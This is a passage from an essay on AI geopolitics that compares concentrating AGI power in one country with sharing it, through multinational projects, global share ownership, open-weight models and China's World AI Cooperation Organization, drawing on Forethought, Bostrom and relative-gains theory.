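When few people hold power, probably none of them has the right values, so each extra person is another chance that someone does. Beyond about 10,000 people, adding more does little except raise the risk of including someone who would ruin everything. That risk matters only if one person could do so alone, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. In its models, the ideal number is between 10,000 and a million, and Forethought thinks that fairness and other considerations the models omit would raise it.

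These results support pluralism less than they seem to. America has more than 200 million eligible voters, far more than the number at which adding people stops helping. If those voters kept control, an American victory would do much better by this measure than a balance of power between two dictators. Forethought similarly argues elsewhere that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from a coalition of democracies to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. Moral uncertainty is therefore a strong argument against rule by a president's inner circle and a much weaker one against rule by American voters.

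The argument still counts somewhat against them. The model assumes that powerholders differ as much as two people picked at random from the whole world, but Americans are more alike than that. If nearly all Americans were wrong about something, people elsewhere would have to correct the mistake.

A future shaped by several value systems can also be better than one shaped by a single system, because people with different values can make deals. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy they could reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. If only a few people held power, perhaps none of them would hold the best values and bargain for them.

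Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) adds a case in which the size of the group matters. A million people each own a galaxy, and each cares a thousand times as much about a private project as about a shared one. Left alone, they all fund their private projects. If they all switched, each would get a million times as much of the shared good and be a thousand times better off. But each would prefer to let the others fund it, so somebody has to collect taxes. Forethought therefore warns against splitting the world into millions of independent communities and wants power spread widely under a government that can tax, which sounds more like a federation than a balance between rival states.

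### People in neither country

About four fifths of people live outside the United States and China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The principle behind this is that people should have a say in rules that bind them, but it is hard to apply. A Brazilian has no more say in a balance between the United States, China and India than in American dominance, although her government could at least play the three powers off against one another. An unelected government's signature on a treaty is also poor evidence that its people agree.

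Forethought is wary of giving every country an equal part. It cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by the army or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multinational AI project. These figures could be a reason to fear that a global vote would weaken checks on power. The argument is uncomfortable because people have used similar ones against nearly every extension of the vote, and 31% is still substantial. The survey also doesn't show that people who distrust elections at home would accept a foreign ruler.

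### Ways of sharing power

The simplest design is a balance among several states with strong AI, in which the others would oppose any state that tried to dominate. It needs no treaty, but it shares power only among governments rich enough to build such systems.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a single project owned by several governments. Its model is Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to own communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, the four English-speaking countries it shares intelligence with, and four countries that are essential to making chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, so that China would be more likely to join later.

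The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the system or whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to switches that could shut them all down. The founders would encrypt the model's weights and each keep a part, so that nobody could use a copy unless six of them agreed.

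The switches and the divided weights would give the Dutch or Canadian government a physical way to stop an American president who broke the rules, which voting rights alone would not. They might fail if a superintelligence were helping him. The project would also have a monopoly, because members would stop training the most advanced models elsewhere and countries that refused to do the same would lose all AI-related trade. So the plan spreads power among its members while giving them joint dominance over everybody else. Forethought admits that the plan is "unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

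Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States, which began with about 61% of the shares, later accepted a 40% limit on its votes. But the satellites didn't give the United States the power to dominate the countries asking for the change, whereas a superintelligence might.

Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a global agency as the main controller of AGI, though he expects immense challenges. Such an agency could represent more people than any other design, but it would also concentrate control in a single institution that somebody could capture.

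*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies and letting the whole world buy shares in them. In one version, a single American company sells shares to anyone, including the Chinese government, perhaps capped at 20% for each country. The US government still regulates the company, but promises in laws and treaties not to seize it. Some of the company's data centres are abroad, where other governments could take them over if the US broke that promise. Chinese officials who owned shares would have less reason to sabotage the company, and American investors would have a reason to oppose nationalising it.

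Bostrom points out that a project owned by the American state would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares the options by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. An American national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. His plan relies on worldwide share ownership, which scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so it is fairer by this measure but still extremely unequal.

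Shares can also separate money from control. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share has one vote and a share in the top class has a thousand. If the founders held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. The host government could also forbid exports, so Bostrom expects rivals to keep their own projects going, if perhaps less urgently. He describes the plan as basically the status quo and says he doesn't have great conviction in it. Its main advantage is that people could start right away, using property law that courts already understand.

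Open-weight models spread the technology without any new institution. A ministry in Brasília can download one, and no foreign government can switch it off. But American firms have most of the world's AI chips, so they could do far more with the same model. The ministry also depends on developers in California or Hangzhou choosing to publish the next version. And once people have copied a model, nobody can recall it, even from people who remove its safeguards.

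Countries in the middle could also cooperate. Forethought suggests that democracies other than the US form a group before approaching Washington, because they would bargain better together. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to build their own "Airbus for AGI". European governments began backing Airbus around 1970, but it took about thirty years to catch up with Boeing, so the second threat would not worry anyone who expected AGI soon.

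### China's organisation

The Chinese government has its own answer to the complaint that a few countries will decide everything. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned delegates from developing countries about an AI "monopoly" (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

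Eight more had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The organisation will be based in Shanghai, but was still settling its leadership and governance. It is independent of the United Nations, although Guterres attended the signing.

Supporters see the World AI Cooperation Organisation as a voice for countries that other institutions overlook. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, emphasises this role and an offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents the organisation as an open alternative to an American approach based on export controls.

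Outlook Business calls the proposal a bid to challenge American influence over the rules, and Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, describes it as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead global standards. It is reasonable to suspect that it serves Chinese influence, because China proposed it, will host it, and would benefit if members adopted Chinese technology along with Chinese standards. That would fit Di Dongsheng's advice to win over developing countries first.

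Members may still benefit, and a country that can't train its own engineers might sensibly accept the training places whatever Beijing's motives are. But nothing in the organisation's reported aims would give members a say over Chinese models or chips, which are the source of the power. The voting rules will be better evidence of the organisation's effect than the speeches. It would spread power if Brazil and Indonesia could outvote China on something China cared about. Otherwise it would mostly spread Chinese influence, as an American club with the same rules would spread American influence.

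### Who gains more

Under all these designs, the United States or China would accept less than it might be able to take. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that AI could make this easy. If the technology made the world vastly richer, a safe share of the new wealth would be worth nearly as much to a country as the whole of it, and conquest would not be worth the risk. He calls the result "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

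Suppose a country can either accept half of the new world's wealth or try to conquer all of it. It values each tenfold increase in its wealth equally, and a failed conquest would leave it as rich as it is today. If half were only twice its current wealth, it should attempt conquest whenever its chance of success was above 50%. If half were a thousand times its current wealth, it would need a 91% chance. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that most people's selfish wishes concern their own lives, so abundance would let people with different values live differently.

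Bostrom agrees that ten solar systems would satisfy nearly any personal need as well as a thousand galaxies would. But some wants are positional, meaning they depend on having more than others, and no amount of growth can give two countries first place. He also doubts that promises of galaxies would seem real enough to reassure a frightened government.

Political scientists argued about a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s. In 1988 Joseph Grieco claimed that states turn down profitable deals if their partners would gain more. He described a state's satisfaction with a deal as:

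*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

*V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how much the state minds the difference between them. If a deal brings America 10 and China 14, *U* is 6 when *k* is 1, so America should accept. When *k* is 3, *U* is −2 and America should refuse, even though the deal would make it richer.

Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states mind a partner's larger gain because the partner might use it to attack. If war would be so damaging that nobody would start one, a state can take its gain of 10 and ignore the other's 14. In the case of AI, China and the United States can safely let each other prosper if both can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI could disarm one of them, even a small difference in gains would be frightening.

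Duncan Snidal showed in the same year that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows. Suppose a state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of the others. With two states, a deal that brings it 10 and its partner 14 leaves it 4 behind. With five states, the same deal puts it 6.5 ahead, because the other four gain an average of only 3.5. If it refuses and two of the others make the same deal, it falls 6 behind.

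The effect is much weaker if two states are far more powerful than the rest. If 70% of America's concern were about China, the deal would be worth only 10 − (0.7 × 14) = 0.2, however many small countries there were. Adding members to an organisation therefore won't do much to calm Washington or Beijing. Spreading chips and advanced models might calm them, if it gave India, Europe and others substantial power.

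### The dangers of several powers

More competitors could intensify the race. Forethought accepts that rival projects have reason to hurry and neglect safety. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives this some support, but the risk in it depended on enmity as well as the number of teams. Whatever the teams knew about each other's capabilities, five teams that valued a rival's success at 0.7 were slightly less likely to cause a disaster than two that valued it at 0.2. If several powers could be sure that none would ever dominate the others, they might dread one another's success much less. This also counts against seeking dominance, because the prospect of being dominated is what makes losing so frightening.

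Misuse is a more serious problem for pluralists. Suppose each state with advanced AI has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, say by releasing an engineered disease. Over twenty years, two such states would have an 18% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and ten would have a 63% chance. A dominant power could forbid everyone else to build the dangerous systems, although nobody could then stop it from misusing its own. Without a dominant power, the states would have to agree on a ban and verify it, which gets harder as their number grows.

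Rival powers could also blackmail one another. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought imagines that Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her what she wants. A government could likewise threaten to mistreat its own citizens unless another government gave in. Forethought thinks that even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value of a future with many powers, and it isn't sure that any legal system could reliably prevent them.

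Balances of power also collapse. Europe's great powers kept one another in check for much of the nineteenth century before they went to war in 1914. In 1964 Kenneth Waltz argued that two powers make a more stable world than several, because each knows whom to watch. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued the opposite the same year, because a state with several rivals can't give its full attention to fighting one of them. But five powers form ten pairs that could come into conflict, while two form only one. AI might also strengthen one power so suddenly that the others have no time to form an alliance.

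This danger is greater during a bid for dominance, because every other power has a reason to attack before the bid succeeds. But the danger would end if the bid succeeded, while a balance of power could break down at any time. Someone who expected a quick and bloodless victory could therefore reasonably prefer it to a balance of power.

The hardest objection for pluralists to answer concerns people living under repressive governments. If AI lets such governments rule forever, a settlement that guarantees every state a place would also protect North Korea's government. An American victory might free those people, and pluralists would be asking them to give up that hope for everyone else's sake.

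Whether one side's victory would be better overall than a plural world depends on how far one trusts the winner. Suppose a plural world would leave a fifth of humanity under permanent repression. An American victory would free them all, unless somebody in America seized permanent power and repressed everyone. If the chance of that is 25%, as in the earlier example, an American victory would leave an expected 25% of humanity under repression, compared with 20% in the plural world. If the chance is 10%, an American victory would be better. A Chinese victory that spread the Communist Party's methods everywhere would be worse than either.

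Expected shares don't reflect whether anyone outside the regime could help the people under it. In the plural world, the other four fifths would still be free and could take in refugees, send information across the border and help if the regime ever weakened. If someone seized power in a dominant America, nobody outside would be left to do this.
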